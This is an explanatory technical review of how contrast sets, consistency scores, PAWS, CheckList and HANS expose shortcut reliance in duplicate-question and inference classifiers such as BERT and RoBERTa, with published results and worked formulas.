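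In one experiment, 18 people each spent two hours testing a BERT model fine-tuned on QQP. Those with no guidance found an average of 2.2 faults they considered worth fixing. Those who had the list of abilities found 5.5, and those who also had templates found 6.2. Thinking of what to test seems to have been the main difficulty, although each group had only six people.

### Accuracy and consistency

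Consistency is the share of contrast sets in which the classifier labels every member correctly. Suppose a test has 100 sets of two examples and the classifier gets 160 of the 200 examples right, for an accuracy of 80%. Its consistency depends on where the 40 errors fall:

- If every error is in a different set, 40 sets contain an error and consistency is 60%.
- If the errors come in pairs, only 20 sets contain errors and consistency is 80%.
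- If errors are independent of each other, the expected consistency is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%.

A rule that can't detect a label-changing edit gives both members of a pair the same answer. It gets one right and one wrong, so its accuracy is 50% and its consistency is 0%. Random guessing also averages 50% accuracy, but its consistency averages 25%. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026), which tests whether classifiers can tell a misogynistic remark from one that quotes or criticizes such language, reports consistency for this reason.

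Kaushik and colleagues trained a network on SNLI's hypotheses without the premises, and its results come very close to the blind rule's. It labeled 69.0% of the original pairs correctly. In the test with revised premises, each hypothesis appears with two new premises, one for each label the original pair didn't have. Because the network doesn't receive the premise, it predicts the same label for all three pairs. If that label is right for the original pair, it is wrong for both revised pairs; otherwise, it is right for exactly one of them. The expected accuracy on the revised pairs is therefore (100 − 69.0)/2, or 15.5%. The network scored 15.4%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

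Consistency also depends on the number of examples in each set. A classifier with 80% accuracy and independent errors has a consistency of 64% on sets of two but 33% on sets of five. Consistency scores can therefore be compared between two classifiers on the same test, but not between tests with different set sizes.

### Results for the models of 2020

Gardner and colleagues tested models that were among the best in early 2020 but are now far behind current ones. BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original IMDb film reviews to 84.2% on the edited ones, with a consistency of 77.8%. On DROP, which asks questions that require counting or arithmetic, F1 fell from 79.9 to 54.2, with a consistency of 39.0%. Across all ten datasets, the losses ranged from 4.6 to 25.7 points.

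As with the film reviews, the researchers themselves lost less accuracy than the models on two other datasets. On PERSPECTRUM, which asks whether a statement is for or against a claim, their accuracy fell from 91.5% to 90.3%. On ROPES, which asks readers to apply a passage of background knowledge to a new situation, their accuracy fell from 76.0% to 73.0%, while the model's fell from 47.7% to 32.5%.

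The researchers didn't test themselves on DROP, where performance fell the most. Some of the DROP edits deliberately added reasoning steps, so they may well be harder for people too. But the added steps can't fully explain the fall in performance. In a sample of 100 edits, the model did best on edits of this kind, with an F1 of 67.5, and worst, at 47.3, on those that changed the order of events or the order in which the question mentioned them.

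When each set has one original and one edit, consistency can't be lower than the sum of the accuracies on the originals and the edits minus 100%, or higher than the smaller of the two accuracies. For the film reviews, the minimum is 93.8 + 84.2 − 100 = 78.0%. BERT's published consistency of 77.8% is close to this minimum but slightly below it, so the three figures can't all come from exactly the same reviews.

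BERT's consistency was near the minimum because it almost never got both versions of a review wrong. With two labels and an edit that changes the correct one, a classifier can get both wrong only by calling the positive review negative and the negative one positive. When BERT made a mistake, it almost always gave both versions the same label. A competent classifier that occasionally missed a subtle edit would also have a consistency near the minimum.

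### Relative consistency

Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, propose a score that takes accuracy into account. They imagine every possible way of distributing the classifier's right answers among the sets. Relative consistency is the share of these ways that give a consistency no higher than the classifier's own. For n sets of two examples, with a right answers in total, the share that gives exactly c fully correct sets is

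P(c) = C(n, c) × C(n − c, a − 2c) × 2^(a − 2c) / C(2n, a)

Here C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y things from x. The first factor counts the ways to choose the fully correct sets. The second counts the ways to choose the sets with exactly one right answer, and the power of 2 counts the ways to choose which of the two answers is right in each of those sets.

With five sets and eight right answers out of ten, c must be 3 or 4. There are 45 ways to place the right answers, of which 10 × 1 × 4 = 40 give three fully correct sets and five give four. A classifier with three fully correct sets has a relative consistency of 40/45, or 89%, and one with four has 100%. Even the lowest possible consistency gets a high score in such a small test, so the measure is useful only with many sets.

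A better classifier can have a lower relative consistency. In one of Johnson and Marasović's examples with 100 sets, a model with 65% accuracy and 45% consistency has a relative consistency of 93.0%, while a model with 75% accuracy and 55% consistency has a relative consistency of 37.1%. They would still choose the second model for practical use. They suggest using relative consistency to compare how well different ways of training encourage a model to get whole sets right.

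They also rescored four of the contrast-set results. The table shows the published figures and the consistency expected if errors were independent, all in percent.

| Dataset | Original | Edited | If errors were independent | Actual consistency | Relative consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSPECTRUM | 90.3 | 85.7 | 77.4 | 78.8 | 97.6 |
| ROPES | 47.7 | 32.5 | 15.5 | 17.6 | 97.8 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 38.0 | 14.0 | 5.3 | 8.0 | 95.2 |
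| UD English (grammatical analysis) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 29.8 | 17.3 | about 0 |

Consistency is almost the same on ROPES and UD English, but only the UD English model's consistency is far below what it would be if its errors were independent. That model had to identify which word a phrase belongs to. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs to "demanded". According to Gardner and colleagues, the model could almost never change its answer when the phrase changed, and seemed to base its answer on the words before the phrase.

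The high relative consistency scores are less impressive than they look because, as in a significance test, a small advantage over chance can give a score near 100% if there are enough sets. ROPES has 974 sets, and its model's consistency is only about two points higher than it would be if the errors were independent. Some of that difference could be due to scoring, since the consistency figure for ROPES accepts answers that nearly match the correct one, whereas the accuracy figures require an exact match.

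Independent errors are also a questionable standard, because the type of edit affects which errors occur together. Johnson and Marasović report results for CondaQA, a set of questions about passages that contain a negation. One model's accuracy was between 66% and 67% for each of three types of edit, but its consistency varied. When the edit paraphrased the negation, consistency was 58.2% and relative consistency was 100%, compared with 42.4% and 10.1% when the edit removed the negation.

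A model that gets a passage wrong will usually get a paraphrase of it wrong too, so its errors come in pairs and consistency is high. When an edit changes the right answer, a model that repeats its wrong answer can be correct on the edited version, so errors tend to fall in different sets. Relative consistency is therefore easier to interpret when the edits are of the same type. Johnson and Marasović acknowledge that their calculation treats all examples as equally difficult and ignores any biases in the model or the dataset.

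### Disputed labels, odd text and editors' habits

An edited test set depends on accurate labels, but people don't always agree on whether an edit changes the meaning. One pair in PAWS consists of a question about why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music and the same question with the centuries swapped. Three of five raters said these were not paraphrases. The other two had a good case, since an explanation of how the music changed would answer both questions. Zhang and colleagues left such pairs out of their experiments, keeping only those on which at least four of the five raters agreed. This removed 1,660 of the 14,325 pairs, or about 12%, so their results apply only to swaps with a fairly clear effect.

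The problem is worse for complicated texts. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, a 2025 evaluation of automated peer review, edits papers to make their reasoning unsound. When people checked the edits, they disagreed on 40% of the changes to conclusions and 33% of the changes to findings. For example, it was unclear whether inserting "significant" made a claim wrong.

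Wrong labels lower consistency more than accuracy. If 5% of the labels are wrong and the mistakes are independent, a perfect classifier scores 95% on accuracy but only about 90% on consistency for sets of two. Checking the labels is therefore important now that language models can write edits in bulk. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) used Google's Gemini to write 3,000 edited SNLI pairs, and people reviewed a random 10% of them.

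A language model labeled the 416 examples in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* without seeing the existing labels, and it agreed with all of them. This is some evidence that the labels are right, but the same run also serves as the model's test result. If the model and the people who wrote the labels shared a misconception, the run couldn't reveal it.

Edited text may also be unnatural. Even when the correct label for a clumsy question is clear, a classifier might fail on it because it has seldom seen such wording. PAWS reduces this risk with its language model and its human check, although neither guarantees that anybody would ask the question. Label-preserving edits help show whether awkward wording caused a failure. If a classifier correctly labels equally awkward paraphrases but fails when the meaning changes, the awkwardness is probably not the reason.

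Kaushik and colleagues measured how recognizable their edits were by training BERT to tell original reviews from revised ones. BERT was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the revised inference pairs, it did about as well as always choosing the more common answer. Editing apparently left fewer traces in the short sentences than in the long reviews.

Editors' habits can also create new surface cues. People who made a review positive often inserted "great", "good" or "best". A simple classifier that weighs individual words scored 91.2% on revised reviews when Kaushik and colleagues trained it on other revised reviews, and 80.0% when they trained and tested it on original reviews. When they trained it on the originals and tested it on revised reviews, it scored 51.0%, about the same as guessing. The revised reviews were therefore easier to classify from individual words,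 but only if the classifier had learned the editors' vocabulary.

Who edits the reviews may also affect the score. BERT scored 88.3% on crowd workers' revisions of 488 reviews and 84.2% on experts' revisions of the same reviews. Gardner and colleagues used the same training data and settings so the scores could be compared. BERT may have scored lower on the experts' revisions because the experts avoided the more obvious edits, but the 4.1-point gap has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so chance could explain much of it.

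### Why a pass doesn't prove competence

Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. A contrast set can show that a classifier's decision rule departs from the intended concept near a particular example, but it can't confirm that the rule follows the concept, because nobody can write and label every possible edit.

A shortcut can pass the set of questions about moving to Australia. A classifier that answers "duplicate" if the two questions name the same countries in the same order would get the original pair and both edits right, for a consistency of 100%. But it would get "How can I move to Australia from Canada?" wrong, because it reverses the order of the countries without changing the meaning. Adding that question to the set would expose the shortcut, though a slightly more complicated rule could pass the larger set.

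If a classifier gets 100 randomly chosen sets of one kind right, its true failure rate on sets of that kind is probably below 3%. Adding more of them would make this estimate more precise but would reveal little about how the classifier handles a different kind of edit.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested a BERT model trained to classify film reviews. The model was 91.5% accurate on ordinary validation examples that contained a negation. It also passed 86.8% of the tests with simple sentences such as "The food is not poor", which should not be classified as negative. But it failed 84.8% of the tests in which the negation came at the end, as in "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." A tester who tried only the simple sentences could easily have concluded that the model understood negation.

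## What have targeted tests found in duplicate-question classifiers?

To find out whether classifiers account for word order, Zhang and colleagues trained six models on QQP, then tested each on QQP's ordinary test set and on 677 PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. They then retrained each model on QQP plus 11,988 other PAWS pairs and repeated the PAWS test.

### Six models on PAWS

The models differ in two ways. Some use context from the whole question, while others use only single words or close neighbours. Some compare individual words across the two questions, while others first reduce each question to a list of numbers. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, then area under the precision-recall curve, both in percent.

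| Model | Uses the whole question as context | Compares words across questions | Trained on QQP, tested on QQP | Trained on QQP, tested on PAWS | Trained on both, tested on PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | no | no | 83.2 / 89.5 | 29.0 / 27.1 | 30.0 / 27.3 |
| BiLSTM | yes | no | 86.3 / 91.6 | 34.8 / 37.9 | 57.6 / 52.3 |
| ESIM | yes | no | 85.3 / 92.8 | 38.9 / 26.9 | 66.5 / 48.1 |
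| DecAtt | no | yes | 87.8 / 93.9 | 33.3 / 26.3 | 67.4 / 51.1 |
| DIIN | yes | yes | 89.2 / 95.2 | 32.8 / 32.4 | 83.8 / 77.8 |
| BERT | yes | yes | 90.5 / 96.3 | 33.5 / 35.1 | 85.0 / 83.1 |

When trained only on QQP, all six models had accuracy above 83% on QQP and below 40% on PAWS. Accuracy fell by 57.0 points for BERT and 54.2 points for the bag-of-words model, so BERT's greater ability to represent word order made almost no difference. ESIM ranked fifth on QQP but had the highest accuracy on PAWS. However, its area under the curve on PAWS was among the lowest, so it may only have been more accurate because it labeled fewer pairs as duplicates.

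### What an accuracy of 33.5% means

A classifier guessing at random would score about 50% on PAWS. BERT got only about 227 of the 677 pairs right (34%), too far below half for chance to explain.

A rule based only on word overlap would do about as badly as BERT on PAWS. The two questions in a PAWS pair have almost the same words, so the rule would classify every pair as a duplicate, and its accuracy would equal the proportion of duplicates in the test.

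Zhang and colleagues report that 31.3% of all 12,665 Quora pairs are duplicates, but they don't give a separate figure for the 677 pairs in the test. That share is probably lower, because the researchers removed pairs of identical questions from the test. These pairs arose when annotators correcting a clumsy question changed it back into the original. The researchers kept them in the training data, where they make up about 8% of pairs. If the same is true of the Quora pairs, removing the identical ones leaves about 3,000 duplicates among 11,700 pairs, or 26%. A classifier that always answered "duplicate" would therefore score around 26% to 31% on the test.

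BERT's 33.5% is only a little higher. If it labeled every duplicate correctly, it must have recognized about 3% to 10% of the non-duplicates.

A badly placed threshold can't explain the result, because BERT's area of 35.1% is only slightly better than a random ranking would get. The pairs all have nearly the same word overlap, so overlap can't help to rank them, and BERT had learned little else from QQP that separated them.

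The pairs were not especially hard for people either. Individual raters agreed with the majority label 95.8% of the time. The researchers had already dropped the pairs on which raters were split, which raised that figure somewhat, but such high agreement still makes it unlikely that two thirds of the labels are debatable.

### Retraining on PAWS

BERT's accuracy on PAWS rose from 33.5% to 85.0% with the extra training pairs, while its accuracy on QQP stayed at 90.5%. So BERT could learn the distinction, but QQP had too few examples that required it. The bag-of-words model, which ignores nearly all word order, gained only one point on PAWS.

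Always answering "not duplicate" would score roughly 69% to 74% on this test. The BiLSTM, ESIM and DecAtt gained 23 to 34 points but still scored below that. Their areas also rose, to around 50%, so they did learn to rank the pairs better than chance, but some of the gain in accuracy may have come from answering "not duplicate" more often. Only DIIN and BERT clearly scored higher than they would have by always answering "duplicate" or always answering "not duplicate".

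DIIN and BERT, the two models that did best, both combine context from the whole question with comparisons between words. Their accuracies after retraining were within 1.2 points of each other, although DIIN has 590,000 parameters and BERT has over a hundred million, so size doesn't explain why they did best. Both also needed many examples. With 6,000 PAWS pairs in training, their areas under the curve rose from about 30% to 74%, and they were still improving when the researchers ran out of pairs.

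Zhang and colleagues found more direct evidence that context matters when they trained and tested the models on PAWS pairs from Wikipedia. The bag-of-words model scored 55.8%, the same as always answering "not a paraphrase", and DecAtt scored 57.1%. When the researchers replaced only DecAtt's representations of single words with the BiLSTM's representations of words in context, its accuracy rose to 68.6%. After additional training on a large set of automatically labelled pairs, the modified DecAtt reached 88.8%, while the original scored 55.8% after the same training.

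### Transfer between Quora and Wikipedia

A model could score well after retraining by learning some peculiarity of the PAWS pairs, such as the kinds of swap the generating program tends to make in Quora questions. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by testing DIIN on pairs from another source. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve in percent.

| Training data | PAWS pairs from Quora | PAWS pairs from Wikipedia |
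|---|---|---|
| QQP | 32.4 | 46.0 |
| QQP and Quora PAWS | 77.8 | 70.5 |
| QQP and Wikipedia PAWS | 58.5 | 92.9 |
| QQP and both | 87.0 | 93.4 |

On the Wikipedia pairs, a random ranking would have an area of about 44%. Training on the Quora pairs raised DIIN's area there by 24.5 points, and training on the Wikipedia pairs themselves raised it by 46.9. On the Quora pairs, training on the Wikipedia pairs raised DIIN's area by 26.1 points, and training on the Quora pairs themselves raised it by 45.4. So a little over half of DIIN's gain from one source carried over to the other, and the rest seems to have been specific to the source.

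Part of the specific gain probably comes from how the researchers made the Wikipedia pairs. Most of the paraphrases are back translations and most of the non-paraphrases are word swaps, so signs of machine translation can help predict the label. That cue doesn't help on the Quora pairs, which include no back translations. When the researchers added another 30,397 word-swapped Wikipedia pairs to the Wikipedia training data, DIIN's area rose from 58.5% to 70.6% on the Quora pairs but only from 92.9% to 93.5% on the Wikipedia pairs.

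### CheckList results for BERT and RoBERTa

PAWS covers one kind of edit. Ribeiro and colleagues used CheckList to test many kinds on BERT and RoBERTa, which has the same basic design as BERT but more pretraining. Both models were fine-tuned on QQP, where BERT's accuracy was 91.1% and RoBERTa's was 91.3%. The table shows the failure rates, in percent, for some of the tests.

| Test | Example | Correct answer | BERT | RoBERTa |
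|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a modifier | "Is Mark Wright a photographer?" / "Is Mark Wright an accredited photographer?" | not duplicate | 78.4 | 78.0 |
| Change "after" to "before" | "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" / "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?" | not duplicate | 98.0 | 34.4 |
| Change "before becoming" to "after becoming" | A person's life before and after becoming an agent | not duplicate | 100.0 | 0.0 |
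| Change a name in one question | India's opinion of Donald Trump and of John Green | not duplicate | 35.1 | 30.1 |
| Change a name in both questions | Replace Hillary Clinton with Nicole Perez | same answer as before | 11.8 | 9.4 |
| Active to passive, same meaning | "Does Anna love Benjamin?" / "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" | duplicate | 65.8 | 98.6 |
| Active to passive, different meaning | "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" / "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?" | not duplicate | 97.4 | 100.0 |
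| Swap the first and second questions | Any pair | same answer as before | 4.4 | 2.2 |

The two models differ greatly in ways that their accuracy on QQP doesn't show. They scored within 0.2 points of each other on the ordinary test, but when question pairs contrasted "before becoming" with "after becoming", one model failed every case and the other failed none.

When two questions were about different people, BERT and RoBERTa still called them duplicates about a third of the time. In another test, Ribeiro and colleagues kept a question's first word and its names and had a language model rewrite everything else. BERT still labeled the original and rewritten questions duplicates in 30.0% of cases, and RoBERTa did so in 32.8%. The researchers conclude that the models anchor on names without accounting for how a name affects the question, and that their high QQP accuracy probably comes from shortcuts.

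Swapping the order of the two questions caused the fewest failures in the table, but it is the easiest test to justify. If one question is a duplicate of the other, the other must be a duplicate of it, under any definition of "duplicate". The failure rates are close to the 3.7% that Chen and colleagues found for their own BERT model.

### Failure rates near 0 or 100

Most of these templates have only one correct answer, so a failure rate near 0% or 100% may mean that the model gave every pair the same answer. RoBERTa's 0% failure rate on "before becoming" and "after becoming" could mean that it understood the difference, or that it answered "not duplicate" to every pair of this form. Its 34.4% failure rate on the questions about eating, which depend on the same two words, is a reason to doubt that it understood.

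A tester could check for a constant answer by adding duplicate pairs of the same form, such as a question about Danielle Bennett's life "before becoming an agent" and one about her life "before she became an agent". A classifier that gives every such pair the same answer would fail on either the original pairs or the added ones.

Ribeiro and colleagues wrote three pairs of tests that come close to this. In each pair, the same kind of change preserves the meaning in one test and alters it in the other. A classifier that always gave the same answer would fail every case in one test and none in the other, for an average failure rate of 50%. Each cell below gives BERT's failure rate first and RoBERTa's second, in percent.

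| Change | Correct answer is "duplicate" | Correct answer is "not duplicate" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add "not" | 81.6 / 88.6 | 18.6 / 0.0 | 50.1 / 44.3 |
| Active to passive | 65.8 / 98.6 | 97.4 / 100.0 | 81.6 / 99.3 |
| Swap two people's names | 81.8 / 100.0 | 71.4 / 100.0 | 76.6 / 100.0 |

For negation, both averages are close to 50%. RoBERTa made no errors on the first test, where it had to tell questions like "How can I become a biased person?" from the same question with "not biased". On the second test, it usually also labeled questions about "a positive person" and "a person who is not negative" as different, though they mean about the same. Both models seem to treat a "not" in only one of the questions as a sign that the questions differ.

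The averages for the other two changes are well above 50%, so the models did worse than a constant answer would. In the passive tests, they tended to answer "duplicate" when the two names came in the same order and "not duplicate" when the order was reversed. These answers are wrong because a passive question such as "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" has to reverse the names to keep the meaning of the active one.

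The results of the name-swapping tests don't fit that explanation or a pure overlap rule. RoBERTa always answered "not duplicate" for pairs like "Is Nicole related to Heather?" and "Is Heather related to Nicole?", which are duplicates. It always answered "duplicate" for pairs like "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?", which are not. The questions in each pair contain the same words, so overlap can't account for the opposite answers. The PAWS results suggest that overlap dominated BERT's answers to realistic questions with swapped words, but the name-swapping results are evidence that the models' decision rules also depended on other features.

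### Duplicates with few shared words

PAWS tests only pairs with high word overlap. An overlap rule also fails on duplicates that share few words, and CheckList includes a mild test of these. Ribeiro and colleagues changed the opening of a question, for instance from "Can I" to "Do you think I can", and paired the new version with the original. BERT missed 69.0% of these duplicates and RoBERTa missed 25.0%.

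Nighojkar and Licato (2021), in *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task*, went much further. They paid crowd workers to rewrite sentences with the same meaning but as different a structure as possible. The payment in dollars for each submission was

reward = m / (1 + e^(5b))²

Here m is 1 if a natural language inference model classified each sentence as implying the other, and 0 if not, and b is the score from BLEURT, a program that rates how similar two sentences are, usually from about −2.2 to 1.1. A valid paraphrase with a BLEURT score of 0 earned 25 cents, and one with a score of −1 earned almost a dollar.

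One worker turned "So, can we please get out of here?" into "So is it okay if we please go?" The task was hard for people too. Only 53.1% of the workers' 5,007 attempts succeeded, meaning that the inference model classified the two sentences as having the same meaning and their BLEURT score was at most 0.5. The researchers also kept the failed attempts, so 64.6% of the pairs in the dataset count as paraphrases.

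They then trained RoBERTa on TwitterPPDB, a set of paraphrases from Twitter, and tested it on these pairs. Because the labels are unbalanced, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of paraphrases and non-paraphrases that the classifier labels correctly. FP is the number of non-paraphrases it labels as paraphrases, and FN is the number of paraphrases it labels as non-paraphrases. A perfect classifier has an MCC of 1, and guessing gives about 0.

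RoBERTa's MCC was 0.222 on the crowd workers' pairs and 0.358 on the test portion of MSRP, a set of sentence pairs from news articles. Its F1 on the workers' pairs was 0.746, lower than the 0.784 it would get by always answering "paraphrase". Nighojkar and Licato then added 3,746 of the workers' pairs to the training data, and the MCC on the remaining pairs rose from 0.218 to 0.440. When they also added many pairs written by a language model, the MCC rose to 0.525.

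These results are weaker evidence about duplicate questions than the PAWS results, because the classifier never trained on QQP and most of the sentences aren't questions. The labels also came from a model that made some obvious mistakes, such as labeling "Fracture a leg!" a paraphrase of "Break a leg!" RoBERTa trained on labels from the same model, so it may have learned some of that model's labeling tendencies as well as improving at paraphrase detection. A low BLEURT score doesn't guarantee low overlap either. "Treatment successful." and "The treatment was succesful." scored −0.871, although they differ only in two short words and a misspelling.

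### Embedding models

All of the results so far are for models published by 2019, which some researchers still use as baselines. *DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) lists BERT's accuracy as 91.0% on QQP and 33.5% on PAWS. It compares BERT with several training methods intended to reduce reliance on shortcuts without using PAWS pairs. The best of these on PAWS reached 57.4%, but only 85.2% on QQP. The method that kept the most accuracy on QQP, at 90.7%, reached 41.8% on PAWS. Always answering "not duplicate" would still be more accurate on PAWS than any of these methods.

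Many systems that search for similar questions now use embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers. The system compares two texts by the cosine similarity of their lists. This is fast because the system can store the lists for every existing question, but the model never processes the two questions together.

In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) tested 29 embedding models on sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and an edit that changes the meaning. They made each edit by converting a sentence into a graph of who did what to whom, changing the graph, and turning it back into text. Two people checked a sample of 200 edits and found that at least 98% had changed the meaning. A model should rate the paraphrase as more similar to the original than the edit is, and guessing scores about 0.5.

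The researchers took paraphrases from PAWS and ChatGPT. The PAWS paraphrases share most of their words with the originals, with an average cosine overlap of 0.9. The ChatGPT paraphrases have an average overlap of only 0.4, so the edit usually looks more like the original than the true paraphrase does. With the PAWS paraphrases, 28 of the 29 models scored above 0.8. With the ChatGPT paraphrases, 18 scored below 0.6, including six below 0.5. The best model, sentence-t5-large, dropped from 0.95 to 0.80. The original sentences also differ between the two sources, but we would expect such a consistent drop from models that rely heavily on shared words. Negations and antonyms misled the models most often, in about 30% of cases, and swapped roles misled them in 21%.

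The high scores on the PAWS paraphrases come from a modified version of PAWS, in which the researchers replaced the original non-paraphrases with their own edits. Deng (2026), in *Computation Over Geometry*, used the original non-paraphrases from the English part of a multilingual version of PAWS, and selected pairs so that paraphrases and non-paraphrases had the same average overlap. Deng measured the area under a different curve, the ROC curve. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen paraphrase scores higher than a randomly chosen non-paraphrase, so guessing gives 0.5 whatever the balance of labels.

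Most embedding models had an area between 0.55 and 0.65, and the best of the 19 reached 0.70. A model with seven billion parameters scored only 0.61. Rerankers, which read both texts together and are usually the second stage of a search system, varied much more. Three from one family scored between 0.89 and 0.94, while three others scored between 0.55 and 0.64. Deng attributes the low scores to training that taught those models to judge whether a passage is relevant to a query. Reading both texts together makes it possible for a model to learn the distinction, but its training must also require it.

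Fine-tuning on PAWS raised three embedding models' areas under the curve to between 0.87 and 0.93, but their areas on QQP pairs with matched overlap fell from 0.81–0.83 to 0.69–0.74. Zhang and colleagues found no such loss on QQP when they trained BERT on PAWS, but their BERT trained on QQP and PAWS at the same time and read both questions together, whereas Deng fine-tuned the embedding models on PAWS alone.

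### Classifiers built on newer language models

Deng also tested general language models with up to 32 billion parameters by training a simple linear classifier on their internal representations, leaving the models unchanged. When a model processed the two sentences separately, the classifier did little better than chance on PAWS. When it processed them together, the area was between 0.90 and 0.96 for most of the recent models with at least 1.5 billion parameters. As a check, Deng replaced the second sentence with an unrelated one, and the area fell to about 0.5. The result also held when Deng replaced the main words of each sentence with made-up ones, so the models are unlikely to have just memorized PAWS during pretraining.

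For a test closer to duplicate detection, Deng built a set from QQP in which each question appears twice, once with a duplicate and once with a non-duplicate of similar overlap. Overlap alone had an area under the curve of 0.52. Comparing the numbers a model produced for each question separately gave 0.58 to 0.62, and a classifier that read both questions together reached 0.80 to 0.83. These newer models can detect much of the difference that overlap misses, but they are far from perfect on Quora's own questions. Some of the shortfall may come from QQP's noisy labels.

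Deng's results most relevant to Zhang and colleagues' experiment come from classifiers trained only on QQP pairs and tested on PAWS. Their areas under the curve were 0.83 and 0.85 with two Qwen models, 0.72 with Llama 3 and 0.70 with Mistral. BERT trained on QQP ranked PAWS pairs barely better than random. The improvement may come from better pretraining, but Deng also trained far fewer parameters than Zhang and colleagues did and used QQP pairs matched for overlap, which would make the overlap cue much less useful during training. Fine-tuning a current model on ordinary QQP and testing it on the same 677 pairs would separate these explanations.

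## Which pattern of results points to which failure?

Zhang and colleagues trained a BERT model on QQP and tested it on 677 PAWS pairs that it had not seen. Its low score shows how it treats new pairs with high word overlap, but not how it treats the training pairs. BERT may have learned nothing from QQP's few non-duplicate pairs with the same words, or it may have memorized all of them and still called the new ones duplicates. Researchers need scores on both training pairs and new pairs to tell which happened.

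### The four-cell comparison

An overfitted classifier scores higher on seen examples, which were in the training set, than on unseen ones. A classifier that relies on a shortcut scores higher on cue-consistent examples than on cue-breaking ones. The table shows the idealized percentage score for each of the four combinations if both labels are equally common. The last two columns show the ordinary scores if 10% of the pairs in both sets are cue-breaking.

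| Classifier | Seen, cue-consistent | Seen, cue-breaking | Unseen, cue-consistent | Unseen, cue-breaking | Training score | Same-distribution test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizer | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Shortcut user | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Does both | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Intended rule | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The memorizer and the shortcut user are the lookup table and the overlap rule from the earlier invented case. The third classifier stores the training pairs that contradict the cue and follows the cue on everything else, so it mislabels every new pair that contradicts the cue. A developer who saw only its ordinary scores of 100% and 90% would conclude that it is a good classifier that overfits slightly.

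This classifier differs from the pure shortcut user only on seen cue-breaking examples, and from a classifier that learned the intended rule only on unseen cue-breaking examples. Of these two kinds of example, a test set like PAWS includes only the unseen ones.

### Filling the cells for QQP

The simplest cue to use for QQP is that both questions contain exactly the same words. Zhang and colleagues found about 1,000 such pairs, roughly 200 of them non-duplicates. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, count 247 same-word non-duplicates. Their training set has 364,000 pairs, or about nine tenths of QQP. If a random split of that size is applied to Zhang and colleagues' figures, the cells come out like this:

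| Cell | Pairs | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Seen, cue-consistent | Same-word duplicates in the training set | 720 |
| Seen, cue-breaking | Same-word non-duplicates in the training set | 180 |
| Unseen, cue-consistent | Same-word duplicates held out | 80 |
| Unseen, cue-breaking | Same-word non-duplicates held out | 20 |

Twenty pairs are too few, because a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 22 points either way. Researchers could add the non-duplicates from PAWS, but a program generated those by swapping words, so the seen and unseen cells would also differ in style.

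Another option is to split the same-word pairs in half and train two classifiers, each on one half plus the rest of QQP. Each same-word pair is then in the training data of exactly one classifier, which gives about 200 pairs in each cue-breaking cell. This applies the earlier memorization score to one kind of pair. The drawback is that each classifier trains on only half of the examples that might have taught it about word order.

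Some pairs in the seen cue-breaking cell have wrong labels, such as "not duplicate" for the two bird questions and for 30 pairs of identical questions. A classifier that reproduces one of these labels has probably memorized the pair, so these pairs help detect memorization. But they should be scored separately, because a classifier that follows the intended rule would be marked wrong on them.

A classifier can also get cue-breaking training examples right by using a second cue. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) reports that, among examples in the inference dataset MNLI whose premise contains all the words of the hypothesis, 2,158 support the overlap cue and 261 contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise has a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A classifier could learn to answer "contradiction" whenever it finds this pattern,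 which would work on new examples too. A high score on cue-breaking training pairs therefore suggests memorization only if the score on similar unseen pairs is much lower.

Training length also affects the results. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, its loss on high-overlap examples without entailment took more than 15 epochs to get close to zero. Developers often stop after three or four. A classifier tested at that point may seem to rely entirely on the shortcut only because it hasn't trained long enough to memorize the exceptions.

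### The direction of errors

A classifier that relies on a shortcut scores below chance on cue-breaking examples, as the invented overlap rule does, because its errors follow the cue. HANS, an inference test set by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, makes this pattern easy to see. In all of its 30,000 examples, which were generated from 30 templates, the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise, but the premise implies the hypothesis in only half of them. In some examples, the hypothesis only reuses words from the premise. In others, it is an unbroken stretch of the premise ("The doctor near the actor danced" contains "the actor danced") or a complete clause of it ("If the artist slept, the actor ran" contains "the artist slept").

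"Right for the Wrong Reasons" trained BERT and three older models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. All four were almost always right when the premise implied the hypothesis. When it didn't, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases.

A single average can hide this pattern. The BERT models that Rajaee and colleagues trained scored 98.5% on the cue-consistent half of HANS and 29.3% on the cue-breaking half. Their average of 63.9% looks like a modest improvement on guessing.

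A simple model helps to interpret such a pair of scores. Suppose that a classifier follows the cue on a share s of the examples, and that on the rest it is right with probability a, whether or not the cue is misleading. Then

accuracy on cue-consistent examples = s + (1 − s)a

accuracy on cue-breaking examples = (1 − s)a

Subtracting the second from the first gives s. For Rajaee and colleagues' BERT, s is 0.985 − 0.293, or about 0.69, and a is 0.293/0.31, or about 0.95. On this reading, BERT follows the cue on about 69% of the examples and is right on about 95% of the others.

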